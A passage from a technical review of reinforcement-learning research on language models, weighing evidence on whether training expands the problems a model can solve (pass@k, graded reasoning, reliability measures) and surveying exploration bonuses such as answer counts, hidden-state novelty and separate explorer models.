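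*Select and Improve* (2026) most directly challenges Yuan and colleagues, reporting a case where even composed training problems were not enough. The task chained calculations in finite-field arithmetic, which uses a limited set of numbers, so that each result fed into the next. Two versions of the model could do the individual calculations, and both went through reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. The version that had seen two-part chains during earlier fine-tuning improved substantially, while the version that had seen no chains did not improve at all.

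The two studies may disagree because they started training on chains of different lengths. If a model that has never combined two skills would do so correctly 5 per cent of the time, most groups of 16 rollouts on two-part problems contain a success. A four-part chain needs three such combinations, so at 5 per cent each it succeeds about once in 8,000 attempts, even if the model makes no other mistakes. Reinforcement learning would then appear to create the skill of composition when training starts with pairs, and to fail when it starts with longer chains. These numbers are hypothetical, and the studies also differ in their tasks and models, but the explanation fits both results. It implies that reinforcement learning still needs a first success before it can teach composition.

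### Searching for information

In most of the experiments so far, the model gives a complete answer in one go. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, studied a model that can search for information before it answers. They measured PASS@(k,T), the share of questions for which at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may use up to T rounds of searching. T matters because some questions need several searches in order. If the model is asked for the nationality of a film's director and doesn't know who directed the film, it must search for the director's name and read the result before it can search for the nationality, so repeated attempts with one search each don't help.

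Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, half of them these "bridge" questions and half comparisons that need two unrelated searches. One copy learned by GRPO with eight rollouts per question, and another by imitating prepared solutions to the same questions. They also included mathematics problems, without a search tool and without any training on mathematics, as a control. These are the results for 100 test questions of each kind, with 64 attempts and up to five searches:

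| Questions | Starting model solved | Imitation solved | Reinforcement learning solved | Gained by reinforcement learning | Lost by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the bridge questions, the curves crossed in the opposite direction from those of Yue and colleagues. With one attempt, the starting model scored slightly higher, 36.3 per cent to 33.5. The trained model overtook it at about four attempts and led by four points at 64 attempts. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what the model can do on tasks that require searches in sequence.

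The numbers are too small to support this firmly. Of the six bridge questions that only one of the two models solved, the trained model solved five. If training had no real effect and each model was equally likely to solve each of these questions, the trained model would do at least this well 11 per cent of the time. With the comparison questions included, the trained model solved ten of 12, which would happen by chance about 2 per cent of the time. That is better evidence of some expansion, but it weakens the claim that sequential searching is what matters, because the gains and losses were the same for both kinds of question. The starting model's own scores are also noisy. More searches should never reduce the number of questions it can solve, yet it solved 84 comparison questions with one search and 81 with three. An earlier checkpoint of the trained model, at step 850 of 1,000, solved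 only one more bridge question than the starting model.

The difference between the two training methods is larger. On bridge questions, the reinforcement-learning model solved nine that the imitation model missed, and missed only one that the imitation model solved. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to the model's own exploration, since both copies saw the same questions. But the imitation model learned from solutions built on a fixed template. After training, it produced about 15 different search sequences per question in 64 attempts, compared with 40 for the starting model. Training it on more varied solutions might have done less damage.

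Zhai and colleagues report expansion at 64 attempts, but they explain it by something like sharpening of the individual steps, which is surprisingly close to the ceiling view. On the five bridge questions that only the trained model solved, the starting model usually found the right first paragraph but then failed to use it in the next search. The trained model's first searches were nearly the same, but it made better use of the results. Zhai and colleagues describe this as reweighting strategies the starting model already had, without adding many new ones.

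They also tried an exploration bonus, which gave an attempt an extra 0.1 if it retrieved a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the same training batch had retrieved. A memory conflict on the shared computers interrupted this run, so its last usable checkpoint was at step 700. On bridge questions, that checkpoint gained four and lost three, for a total of 78. The main run also scored 78 at step 850 and reached 81 after 1,000 steps, so the test does not show whether the bonus helped or hurt. Zhai and colleagues suggest that the bonus had little room to help, because the model trained without it already tried about 45 different search sequences per question.

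### Telling the conditions apart

Many of these experiments combine several conditions that might explain expansion, but some of Sun and colleagues' further tests separate them. Their model learned nothing about the HAS puzzles from an all-or-nothing reward, so an unfamiliar task is not enough to produce expansion. An unfamiliar task does leave more room for expansion than a benchmark like MATH500, where ProRL's base model had almost no room to improve.

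Partial reward does not guarantee success either. On PREPEND, a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the share of tests passed rose slightly and then stalled, and the model never wrote a program that passed them all. A program can pass many tests for reasons that have little to do with solving the puzzle, and rewarding those passes then does not lead the model to a full solution.

Partial reward is not always necessary. Sun and colleagues instead trained the model on basic Manufactoria puzzles, then on an intermediate family, and finally on HAS. When the intermediate puzzles involved matching repeated patterns, the model then mastered HAS almost completely. When they involved reading colours as binary numbers, it made little progress on HAS, although the two intermediate families were about equally difficult. Training on an easier task can help a model first succeed on a harder one, but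 apparently only if both tasks need the same skill.

The effect of interacting with an environment is harder to isolate. The model had no search tool for Zhai and colleagues' mathematics problems, but it had not trained on mathematics either, so the lack of a net gain there is weak evidence about whether a tool is necessary. Their bridge questions also require the model to combine steps, which may help even without a tool, as the Countdown results suggest. To separate these effects, researchers could train a model on the same bridge questions with all the relevant paragraphs in the prompt. If coverage grew as much as it did with searching, the gain would come from combining information rather than from interaction.

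## What success in many attempts shows

Yue and colleagues treat a problem as within a model's reach if at least one of hundreds of attempts gives the right answer. Under this rule, the base model may get credit for answers it reached by luck. The rule also makes the line between sharpening and expansion depend on task length, because a model that can do each step of a long task may still almost never finish it.

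### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The answer to an AIME problem is always a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random 1,024 times would have a 64 per cent chance of hitting the right answer to any given problem at least once. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) give an extreme case in *Beyond Pass@k*, using a set of probability problems whose test answers take only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the starting model solved every problem.

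Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, count an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT) are correct. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, uses the same formula as pass@k with this stricter definition of success.

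Suppose a model answers a problem correctly in eight of 1,024 attempts, but only one of the eight contains valid reasoning. Its pass@128 is 66 per cent, and its CoT-Pass@128 is 12.5 per cent.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained from it using the DAPO recipe. They used a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to grade the reasoning. They prompted it to look for calculation errors, faulty logic, misused concepts and missing steps, then answer yes or no. It graded each solution three times, and they report separate results for solutions that passed at least once, at least twice and all three times.

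When only final answers were graded, the base model caught up with the trained model and sometimes overtook it, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning was graded too, the trained model led on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts (K) up to 1,024. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorized its answers. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model already solved most problems with correct reasoning, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

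The result also depends on the starting model. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B was trained from a distilled model and had no clear lead over it in mathematics at large K, even when the reasoning was graded. Wen and colleagues suspect that the distilled model had already learned most of what it could from answer-based rewards. Their evidence for expansion in mathematics therefore comes from one pair of models and 60 AIME problems.

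In one flawed solution, Qwen2.5-32B assumed that a rhombus was a square and misplaced the point where its diagonals cross, but still reached the correct answer, 480. In another, it had to count the red and blue colourings of an octagon's corners that meet a certain condition. It counted 20, 40 and 46 colourings with two, three and four blue corners. The correct counts are 28, 56 and 22, but both sets add up to 106, so the final answer was right. With so many attempts, a correct answer like this can be luck, but the model may also have seen the answer in its training text.

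Rewarding only the final answer can improve reasoning if valid reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose 20 per cent of attempts are valid, and valid attempts reach the right answer 90 per cent of the time, while flawed ones do so 10 per cent of the time. In a large group, the average advantage is then about +1.46 for valid attempts and −0.36 for flawed ones. But a right answer gets the same reward whether its reasoning is valid or flawed. When Wen and colleagues repeated DAPO's training, the model learned to answer most training questions correctly almost every time. On those questions, the median share of right answers with valid reasoning was about 70 per cent. The model learns nothing from a group in which every answer is correct, so the reward can no longer correct the remaining flaws.

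### Hand checks and program tests

Yue and colleagues anticipated the guessing problem and checked for it by reading solutions to questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For each model, they took the questions it answered correctly in more than 0 but less than 5 per cent of attempts, and read every solution with a right answer. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of its 25 such questions, and the trained model to 23 of its 25.

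The AIME 2024 analysis first excluded problems that were easy to guess. A problem counted as easy to guess if a 7B base model, answering without any reasoning, got it right occasionally but less than 5 per cent of the time. The pass@k curves for the remaining 18 of the 30 problems looked much as before. Among the hardest problems that each model still solved, the base model had a valid solution to five out of six and the trained model to four out of six. The base model's count leaves out a seventh problem, whose solution skipped too many steps to judge.

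These checks are evidence that guessing is not the main cause of the crossing curves, at least for the 7B models. They suggest that the base model usually has a real solution among its right answers, and that the trained model benefits from luck about as often. But the AIME check covers only a dozen cases, and Wen and colleagues tested a different, larger pair of models. The two results are also compatible, because if a base model solves most problems properly and guesses two or three more, those few can decide which model leads on a 30-problem benchmark.

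The evidence from programming is divided, and guessing cannot explain it, because a program is unlikely to pass every test by luck. Yue and colleagues found that the starting models overtook Code-R1 and DeepCoder as the number of attempts grew. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of its starting model on most of six versions of the benchmark LiveCodeBench, with up to 1,024 attempts. Skywork-OR1-7B also stayed ahead on the latest version they tested, where only the medium and hard problems separated the models when many attempts were allowed. However, Wu and colleagues counted twice as many losses as gains for AceReason across their own benchmarks.

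### How far to trust the grader

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their grader makes mistakes and sometimes gives different verdicts on the same solution. They checked it by hand, mainly on problems where the base model reached the right answer a few times but the grader rejected the reasoning every time, and they agreed that the reasoning had critical errors. Checking rejected solutions can show whether the grader rejected valid reasoning, but not whether it accepted flawed reasoning elsewhere.

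Grading three times helps only if the grader's mistakes are independent. If the grader accepts a flawed solution 20 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it accepts that solution all three times with a probability of 0.8 per cent. If it overlooks the same error every time, repetition doesn't help. Trained models may also learn to write in a way that hides errors from the grader, and Wen and colleagues note that this could explain their results.

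A strict grader can also reject a solution whose method is sound. Yue and colleagues present an AIME solution by a 7B base model as an example of correct reasoning. After two failed starts, the model sets up the right equation but gets two sums wrong, writing 1,924 instead of 2,024 and 805 instead of 905. The two errors happen to cancel, so the final answer, 73, is right. Wen and colleagues' grading prompt lists calculation errors as faults, so their grader would probably have rejected the solution.

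Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, compared the quality of solutions without using a grader. They collected up to eight correct solutions per training question from a 1.5B base model and from its trained version, then fine-tuned the base model on each set. The base model's test accuracy rose from 62.6 to 63.4 per cent with its own solutions and to 74.2 per cent with the trained model's solutions, close to the trained model's own accuracy of 74.8 per cent.

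Kim and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning led the model to write good responses that it did not write before. The experiment shows that the trained model's typical correct solutions were much more useful for teaching, but the base model may already have written a few like them. Training also did not widen the range of questions the model could solve. Of the test questions that the base model got right one to four times in 256 attempts, about one in six had no correct attempts after training.

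### When each step gets more reliable

Suppose a task has 20 steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It then completes the task about once in a million attempts. Even with 8,192 attempts, the largest number in Wu and colleagues' tests, it has less than a 1 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If training raises the success rate per step to 99 per cent, the model completes the task 82 per cent of the time. This is sharpening at the level of single steps, because the base model could already do each of them, but it is expansion at the level of the whole task, because the base model would be very unlikely to complete it in any practical number of attempts.

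Crossing curves on fairly short mathematics problems are therefore a poor guide to performance on long tasks. A model could lose some coverage of short problems while becoming able to finish long tasks that its base model would never finish.

One reply is that this gain still has a limit, although a much higher one. Training can raise a step's success rate to at most 100 per cent, and only if the base model sometimes gets that step right. If 19 of a task's 20 steps reach 99 per cent but the other stays at one in a million, the model completes the task less than once in a million attempts.

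This ceiling limits the kinds of step a model can take more than the length of the tasks it can finish. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row, and raising that rate to 99.9 per cent extends the run to 693 steps. Whether the ceiling matters in practice depends on how many valuable tasks need a step that the base model never takes. Such tasks are hard to count because a step has no natural size. A new proof technique might count as one step that the base model never takes, or as a hundred small steps that it takes all the time.

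The calculation also assumes that one mistake ruins the attempt. If the base model could detect each wrong step and try again, it would need only two tries per step on average, or 40 in all. Training the model to check its work could therefore produce the same jump without making the individual steps more reliable.

### Why the winner depends on the test

Pass@k curves can cross more than once. This would happen on a hypothetical benchmark of 100 problems if training raised the success rate from 50 to 90 per cent on 40 problems, lowered it from 5 to 0.5 per cent on 30, and raised it from 0.02 to 0.2 per cent on the last 30.

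| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 36% |
| 32 | 64% | 46% |
| 1,024 | 76% | 96% |

A researcher who stopped at 32 attempts would report that training had narrowed the model's coverage, while one who continued to 1,024 would report that it had widened. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, considers the share of problems at or below each success rate and how much training changes that share. Liu proves that the pass@k curves from before and after training cross at most as many times as this change switches sign. Training that keeps the problems in the same order of difficulty can still produce two crossings, as in the invented benchmark, although Liu states that it allows at most one. The curves do cross at most once if training raises the success rate on every problem that started above some level and lowers it on every problem that started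 below.

Liu also argues that reinforcement learning cannot expand the set of problems a model can solve and can only raise pass@1 by lowering pass@k. The theory assumes that training changes how often a model uses each strategy, but not how well each strategy works on each problem. If each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy solves, any gain in pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. If the hardest problems also depend entirely on strategies with below-average success, the base model must have a higher pass@k than the trained model at large k. But the theory doesn't cover training that makes individual steps more reliable, so it cannot rule out that reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve on long tasks.

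Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure that makes reliability explicit. Cover@τ is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a proportion τ of its attempts. Pass@k is a weighted average of this measure:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ

At k = 1, every threshold τ has equal weight. At k = 1,024, half the weight falls on thresholds below 0.07 per cent. On a version of the probability problems that differed from the training set, the base model was well ahead at large k and at thresholds below 1 per cent, but its coverage had dropped sharply at 2.5 per cent. Across five such sets, the base model solved 14.9 per cent of problems at a threshold of 20 per cent and 1.1 per cent at a threshold of 80 per cent. A model trained with GRPO solved 22.7 and 12.0 per cent at the same thresholds.

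The reliability threshold in Cover@τ removes most lucky guesses, but it also removes valid solutions that the base model finds only rarely. The dispute is about these rare solutions, since nobody doubts that training makes a model more reliable. Cover@τ is therefore a better measure of how useful a model is than of whether training added anything new.

Longer training can also reverse the result. On MATH500, the base model that Yue and colleagues used had a pass@256 of 96.2 per cent. The trained model scored 97.2 per cent after 150 steps of GRPO, 96.0 after 300 and 95.4 after 450. Out of 500 problems, it was five ahead of the base model at 150 steps and four behind at 450. AIME 2024 is noisier still because it has only 30 problems, and the 7B base model led there by four. If each of those four had been equally likely to favour either model, all four would have favoured the base model one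 time in 16.

Yue and colleagues found that the base model's performance drops at temperatures above 1.0, while the trained model's stays fairly stable, so a comparison at a high temperature would favour the trained model. They used 0.6, where both did best. Answer length also matters, because longer attempts use more computation. If a trained model writes four times as much per attempt, giving both models 256 attempts gives it four times the computation. A tight limit on length instead puts the model that writes more at a disadvantage, because it cuts off long solutions before they reach an answer.

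### What a fair test would fix in advance

Researchers would have to choose the budget before seeing the curves, and the right budget depends on the question. To find out what training could have reinforced, they could use the number of rollouts each problem receives over a whole run. To find out what users gain, they could use the number of attempts a user would pay for, measured in tokens. They should also choose the checkpoint in advance and tune each model's temperature on problems not used in the test.

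The benchmark should contain hundreds of problems that appeared after the base model's training data ended, and the base model should fail many of them. If the answers must be programs or formal proofs, a guess is unlikely to be correct. If a model has to grade the reasoning, people should check random samples of the solutions it accepts and the solutions it rejects, without knowing which model wrote them.

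Claiming that training expanded what a model can solve also requires a threshold for what counts as outside the base model's reach. Kim and colleagues set it at a success rate between 0.1 and 1 per cent. But 256 straight failures only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below about 1.2 per cent. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 per cent with the same confidence takes about 3,000 straight failures. The base and trained models also need to retry the problems that seem newly solved, because some will seem so by luck.

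On long tasks, researchers could also test the base model on one step at a time, giving it the correct work up to that step. If it succeeds fairly often at every step, training has mainly made existing abilities more reliable. If it fails thousands of times at a step that the trained model usually gets right, training has added something the base model could not do in that many attempts, even when given the correct earlier work.

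## Exploration bonuses tried on language models

None of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared rewards a model for trying something new. On Montezuma's Revenge, PPO without a bonus scored less than a third of what it scored with RND, so someone who had tested only agents without a bonus might have concluded that reinforcement learning could get no further in that game. The evidence for a ceiling in language models could mislead in the same way, because it also comes from training without a bonus. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) add in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* that bonuses helped game agents learn complex behaviour from scratch, whereas a language model starts with a great deal of knowledge that could guide its search.

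Ordinary sampling also wastes many attempts on repeated mistakes. In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) drew 24 independent attempts per problem from Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, and counted how many wrong attempts repeated an earlier mistake on the same problem. A repeat meant the same wrong final answer in mathematics, or the same failing test output in programming. On MBPP+, a set of short programming problems, 77 per cent of Qwen's errors and 78 per cent of Olmo's were repeats. The figures for Qwen and Olmo were 62 and 41 per cent on LiveCodeBench, and 46 and 47 per cent on MATH-500.

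Avoiding repeated wrong answers could help a lot on hard problems. Suppose 0.1 per cent of a model's answers to a problem are right, and 90 per cent are wrong answers it has already tried. If it could avoid those repeats, 1 per cent of its answers would be right.

GRPO did not search better than independent sampling in these tests. After 24 checked answers per problem on four benchmarks, independent sampling from Qwen3-8B had solved 77.4 per cent of the problems, and GRPO had solved 77.8 per cent. With Olmo the figures were 78.2 and 78.0 per cent. So few answers leave little time for training to have an effect. But when Chen and colleagues showed the models their previous attempt with feedback, without training them, Qwen solved 80.8 per cent and Olmo 84.5 per cent. Seeing a previous attempt doesn't always prevent a model from repeating it, however. On MATH-500, where the feedback was only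 "correct" or "incorrect", Qwen repeated the wrong answer it had just seen in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent expected from independent sampling.

Cui, Long and colleagues (2026) report a similar narrowness in *The Model Knows Another Way*. A Qwen2.5 model's attempts at any one problem mostly followed a single strategy, although the model could use others when instructed to. When every attempt in the first group had failed, further attempts with the best alternative strategy solved more problems than the same number of ordinary attempts. This comparison is optimistic because a learner would not know in advance which alternative was best. Their proposed training method, which has to choose a strategy without that knowledge, recovered 26 per cent of the initially unsolved problems, compared with 17 per cent for GRPO. Some all-fail groups therefore result from narrow sampling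 rather than a lack of ability.

### What counts as new in text

An exploration bonus needs a rule for deciding what is new. Counting exact responses works no better than counting exact Atari screens, because two long solutions almost never match token for token. A model could also keep collecting the bonus by rewording one solution.

Final answers are much easier to count. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) found that base models gave fewer than 50 different answers per mathematics question on average, even over many attempts. But counting answers ignores the reasoning, so it treats two different proofs of the same result as one. It also doesn't apply to tasks without a short final answer.

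The third option is to compare the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes as it processes each token. Two solutions that use the same method in different words may have similar hidden states, so comparing these states might measure novelty better than comparing text.

A simpler approach makes the model's choice of tokens more random. Token entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. It is 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely, and 0.06 if one of the two has a probability of 99 per cent. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (Punjwani and Goldblum, 2026) cites findings that entropy falls sharply early in training, a drop called entropy collapse. A model with very low entropy writes nearly the same solution in every rollout, so a group of rollouts rarely contains both a success and a failure to learn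 from.

An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its probability more evenly, but this may change only the wording of a solution. Entropy bonuses did not help on hard problems in the experiments behind POPE, a method that gives the model part of a known solution to start from. Token entropy can even rise while answers become less varied. When Punjwani and Goldblum trained Qwen3-1.7B with DAPO, its token entropy rose from 0.237 to 0.251, while the average number of different answers per AIME 2024 problem fell from 8.9 to 8.5.

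### Counting final answers

Song and colleagues first measured how well ordinary training explores. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, either on 7,500 problems from the MATH collection or on 3,840 harder ones from DAPO's training set. Throughout training, they counted the problems solved at least once so far and compared that count with how many the base model solved with the same number of attempts.

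The model in training was ahead at first because it quickly got better at the easier problems. Its progress then slowed, and the untrained base model eventually overtook it in the number of problems solved at least once. A problem still counts as solved after any one rollout has solved it, so forgetting solutions cannot explain the difference.

This result is surprising because an all-fail group produces no reward-driven update. If training on one problem had no effect on the others, the model would attempt unsolved problems just as the base model does and could not fall behind it. Training on solved problems must therefore have changed how the model attempted the unsolved ones. Song and colleagues found that it gave fewer different answers to unsolved problems than the base model did, which they call the transfer of diversity degradation. Training on some problems can evidently hurt exploration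 on others as well as help it, since practice on easy problems may teach habits that don't suit harder ones.

To make the model try other answers, Song and colleagues count how often it has given each final answer to each question. An answer with a count of N earns

bonus = min(1, 1/√N)

This is the count-based bonus from games, applied to answers instead of states. The bonus is multiplied by 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the model, and added to the rollout's advantage. A group in which every rollout fails now affects training, because a rare wrong answer gets a larger bonus than a common one.

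A model could exploit this bonus by writing the same solution every time and ending it with a random number. Song and colleagues therefore leave the final answer's tokens out of the update, so the bonus affects only the reasoning before the answer.

The bonus consistently increased the number of training problems solved, especially on the harder set, but it did not consistently improve test scores. Song and colleagues suspect that the plain bonus harms performance on new problems because it is always positive, so it keeps encouraging wrong answers after the first visit. In a game, the bonus encourages the repeated visits a learner may need to estimate a state's value. With a verifier, one attempt shows whether an answer is correct, so repeating an answer that has earned 0 gives no new information about it.

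They solve this by subtracting a baseline, so that the signal can become negative. One version subtracts the average bonus of the other rollouts in the group. Another subtracts a constant. With a constant of 0.5, an answer with a count of one gets +0.5, an answer with a count of four gets 0, and an answer with a count of 100 gets −0.4. On the MATH problems they used a constant of 1, so the signal was never positive and only penalized repetition. They switch the signal off if every answer in a group is correct, because otherwise it would discourage the model from repeating the right answer.

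They also tried a penalty based on the current group alone, which lowers a rollout's score according to how many others in the group gave the same answer. The table shows average test scores on MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. In each cell, the first number is pass@1 at the best checkpoint and the second is pass@32 at the end of training, both in per cent:

| Model and training problems | GRPO | Plain bonus | Bonus minus constant | Group penalty |
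|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 23.1 / 39.5 | 23.6 / 42.5 | 24.2 / 41.7 | 24.1 / 42.6 |
| Llama, harder set | 21.8 / 36.2 | 21.4 / 38.8 | 24.3 / 39.3 | 22.9 / 41.0 |
| Qwen, MATH | 38.5 / 59.3 | 37.9 / 58.2 | 39.5 / 57.8 | 39.0 / 61.0 |
| Qwen, harder set | 40.3 / 58.0 | 39.7 / 58.0 | 41.9 / 58.9 | 41.3 / 59.4 |

Subtracting a constant gave the best pass@1 in all four settings, by 1.0 to 2.5 percentage points over GRPO. It solved slightly fewer training problems than the plain bonus but more than GRPO. Subtracting the group average also raised pass@1 over GRPO in every setting, though by less. The group penalty kept more variety at the end of training, producing 5.4 different answers per group of eight on unsolved problems, compared with 4.8 for GRPO.

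The reason the baseline helps is not fully clear. Song and colleagues note that a constant baseline does not change the average update, so its benefit must depend on its effect in small samples. Negative signals may help keep answers varied, as they seemed to do when Yao and colleagues trained a model only on below-average rollouts.

Song and colleagues came closer to testing expansion when they trained only on 996 problems that Llama had failed in all 512 attempts. The versions with a bonus solved more of these problems than GRPO did, but training on them did not meaningfully improve test scores with any method.

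Lucky guesses could explain both results. If a model gives only a few dozen different answers to a question, a reward for untried answers will sometimes lead it to the right one by elimination. The verifier then rewards the reasoning before that answer, even if the reasoning is wrong. Grading the reasoning in these new successes would show how many were lucky guesses.

The theory in the paper also shows that counting answers helps only if trying one chain of reasoning reveals something about others. Song and colleagues model each chain as one lever on a machine, with K levers that lead to only m different answers. If trying one lever reveals nothing about the others, the learner needs a number of tries proportional to K in the worst case. If it reveals all the others that lead to the same answer, the learner's losses depend on m and not on K, and m might be 50 when K is a million. Real models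 are somewhere in between, since learning to avoid one wrong argument probably discourages some, but not all, of the others that reach the same answer.

### Novelty in hidden states

Tuyls and colleagues measure novelty with hidden states instead of answers. For each response they average the last layer's hidden states over all tokens and compress the result to a list h of 512 numbers. The bonus is

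bonus = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, with Σ = λI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ

where the sum runs over the responses used for comparison and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The matrix Σ records how often those responses pointed in each direction, so the bonus works like a visit count that similar responses share. Say 15 of 16 rollouts have identical lists of length 1, the last one points in a perpendicular direction, and λ is 1. Each of the 15 then gets a bonus of 1/16, and the odd one out gets 1/2.

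They first tested this measure without any training. The model writes a large pool of responses, and the algorithm picks a few to send to the verifier. It starts with a random response, then repeatedly adds the one most novel relative to those already picked. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this improved verifier efficiency by over 50 per cent compared with random picks on four sets of mathematics and programming problems. The benefit was largest on hard questions. On the hardest puzzles in Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, the model Phi-4 needed a third as many checks.

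As in the theory of Foster and colleagues, the method reduces how many outputs need checking, but the model still has to generate the whole pool. Tuyls and colleagues also tried it on protein design, where a real check needs laboratory work, so they used the confidence scores of a structure-prediction program instead. Finding a plausible protein among 2,048 generated ones took 240 checks on average with random selection and 6.7 with novelty-based selection.

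The method's success depends on the quality of the model's hidden states. The strongest models almost always benefited, but the weakest, such as one with 0.5 billion parameters, gained nothing or did worse. The method also failed to help when the pool of responses was sampled at a temperature of 1.5. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that incoherent responses score as novel without being more likely to be right.

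They then added the bonus to the reward in GRPO and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. During training, the bonus compares each rollout only with others from the same batch and keeps no record of earlier ones. The model trained with ordinary GRPO did worse than the base model when both had many attempts, as Yue and colleagues also found. The model trained with the bonus matched or beat the base model with many attempts and lost little with few. On AIME 2024, it solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the ordinary GRPO model did in 256.

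Tuyls and colleagues take this as a sign that exploration can go beyond sharpening. They also find that, compared with its own solutions, the base model assigns lower probability to those of the model trained with the bonus and higher probability to those of the GRPO model. Both results show that the bonus counteracts narrowing, but they are weaker evidence of new abilities. A model that keeps its base model's coverage has not necessarily extended it, and improbable text can be unusual wording instead of a new method.

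### A separate model for exploring

Punjwani and Goldblum report that adding a novelty bonus to the reward made DAPO slightly worse. Their bonus was RND's prediction error, but instead of game screens, RND's input was the hidden states from three of the model's layers, averaged over the response.

Only correct rollouts received the bonus. When all rollouts received it, training became unstable, because the model could raise its reward by writing novel nonsense. GRPO's formula may worsen this problem. For example, all 16 rollouts in a group might be wrong, with 15 receiving the same small bonus and one receiving a larger one. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the unusual rollout an advantage of +3.87, no matter how much larger its bonus is. A single correct rollout among 15 wrong ones would get the same advantage.

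Even with this restriction, the same model has to try approaches that often fail and also become reliable, and these goals conflict. It could also lose abilities that the reward doesn't measure. For instance, a mathematics verifier cannot detect that a model has become worse at following instructions, so the reward doesn't correct the damage.

Their method, Exploration-Distillation, therefore gives the two jobs to separate copies of the model. The explorer trains with the novelty bonus. The algorithm then collects the explorer's correct solutions, discards any that are too long or get stuck in repetition, and keeps the shortest remaining solution to each problem, up to 500 in all. The second copy, called the student, learns to imitate these solutions and then trains with DAPO, without a bonus. The cycle can repeat, with the next explorer and the next student both starting from the current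 student.

These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B, averaged over AIME 2024 to 2026, MATH500 and Minerva:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 43.4% | 73.8% |
| DAPO | 45.6% | 74.6% |
| DAPO with the novelty bonus | 45.1% | 74.4% |
| DAPO, four times as many steps | 47.3% | 76.2% |
| Explorer and student, one round | 48.9% | 77.8% |
| Explorer and student, several rounds | 51.8% | 83.0% |

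The full method beat the base model by 9.2 points with 64 attempts, which is expansion at that number of attempts. It used as many reinforcement-learning updates as the ordinary DAPO run, divided between explorers and students. The student also had a short imitation phase, so the longer DAPO run is the more demanding comparison, and the full method still led it by 4.5 points with one attempt and 6.8 with 64.

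The same ranking appeared with Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3-3B. Adding the bonus directly to DAPO lowered pass@1 by about half a point in all three models. It also pushed scores on general tests of knowledge, logic and instruction following modestly below the base model's, a loss the student avoided.

Because the explorer is separate from the student, it can be far more erratic than a model that people will use. With a bonus weight of 0.75, explorers gave an average of 14.4 different answers per AIME 2024 problem, and the resulting student gave 10.0, compared with 8.5 for ordinary DAPO. When Punjwani and Goldblum raised the weight to 2, the explorers' average rose to 23.6, but the student's fell to 7.9, below the ordinary DAPO figure.

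Answers could become more varied only because the mistakes did, so the researchers also used a trained classifier to judge whether two solutions take the same approach. The base model produced about one distinct approach per ten attempts, and the final student produced about one per seven. Ordinary DAPO slightly reduced the number of distinct approaches.

Imitation and further training both contributed to the result. On AIME 2024, students that imitated the filtered solutions and then trained further scored 52.8 per cent, compared with 50.1 per cent for ordinary DAPO. Students that only imitated the filtered solutions scored 49.8 per cent, as did students that learned from unfiltered solutions before further training.

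These tests do not show how much of the improvement came from novelty. Learning from short, correct solutions and then restarting reinforcement learning might help even without the explorer's bonus. Replacing RND with either of two other novelty measures, one adapted from Tuyls and colleagues, lowered the one-round score by at most 1.6 points, so the procedure may matter more than the choice of bonus. Running the procedure with the bonus weight set to zero would separate its effect from that of the bonus.

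The experiments were also small. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, and each standard run used 19,200 rollouts (300 steps, each with four problems and 16 rollouts per problem), compared with millions in ProRL's long run. The main results come from one paper, and its score table gives no error margins. It is unclear whether the base model would catch up with the student if both had thousands of attempts.

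### Which features carry over from games

In Montezuma's Revenge, a novelty bonus guides the agent before it has scored any points, because reaching an unfamiliar room often brings it closer to a key or a door. A new wrong answer to a mathematics problem usually brings the model no closer to the right one. If 40 of the 1,000 possible answers to an AIME problem have failed, 960 remain, and the failures are little help in choosing which to try next. Novelty helps only when it makes the model try a different method, and most of those methods may still be wrong.

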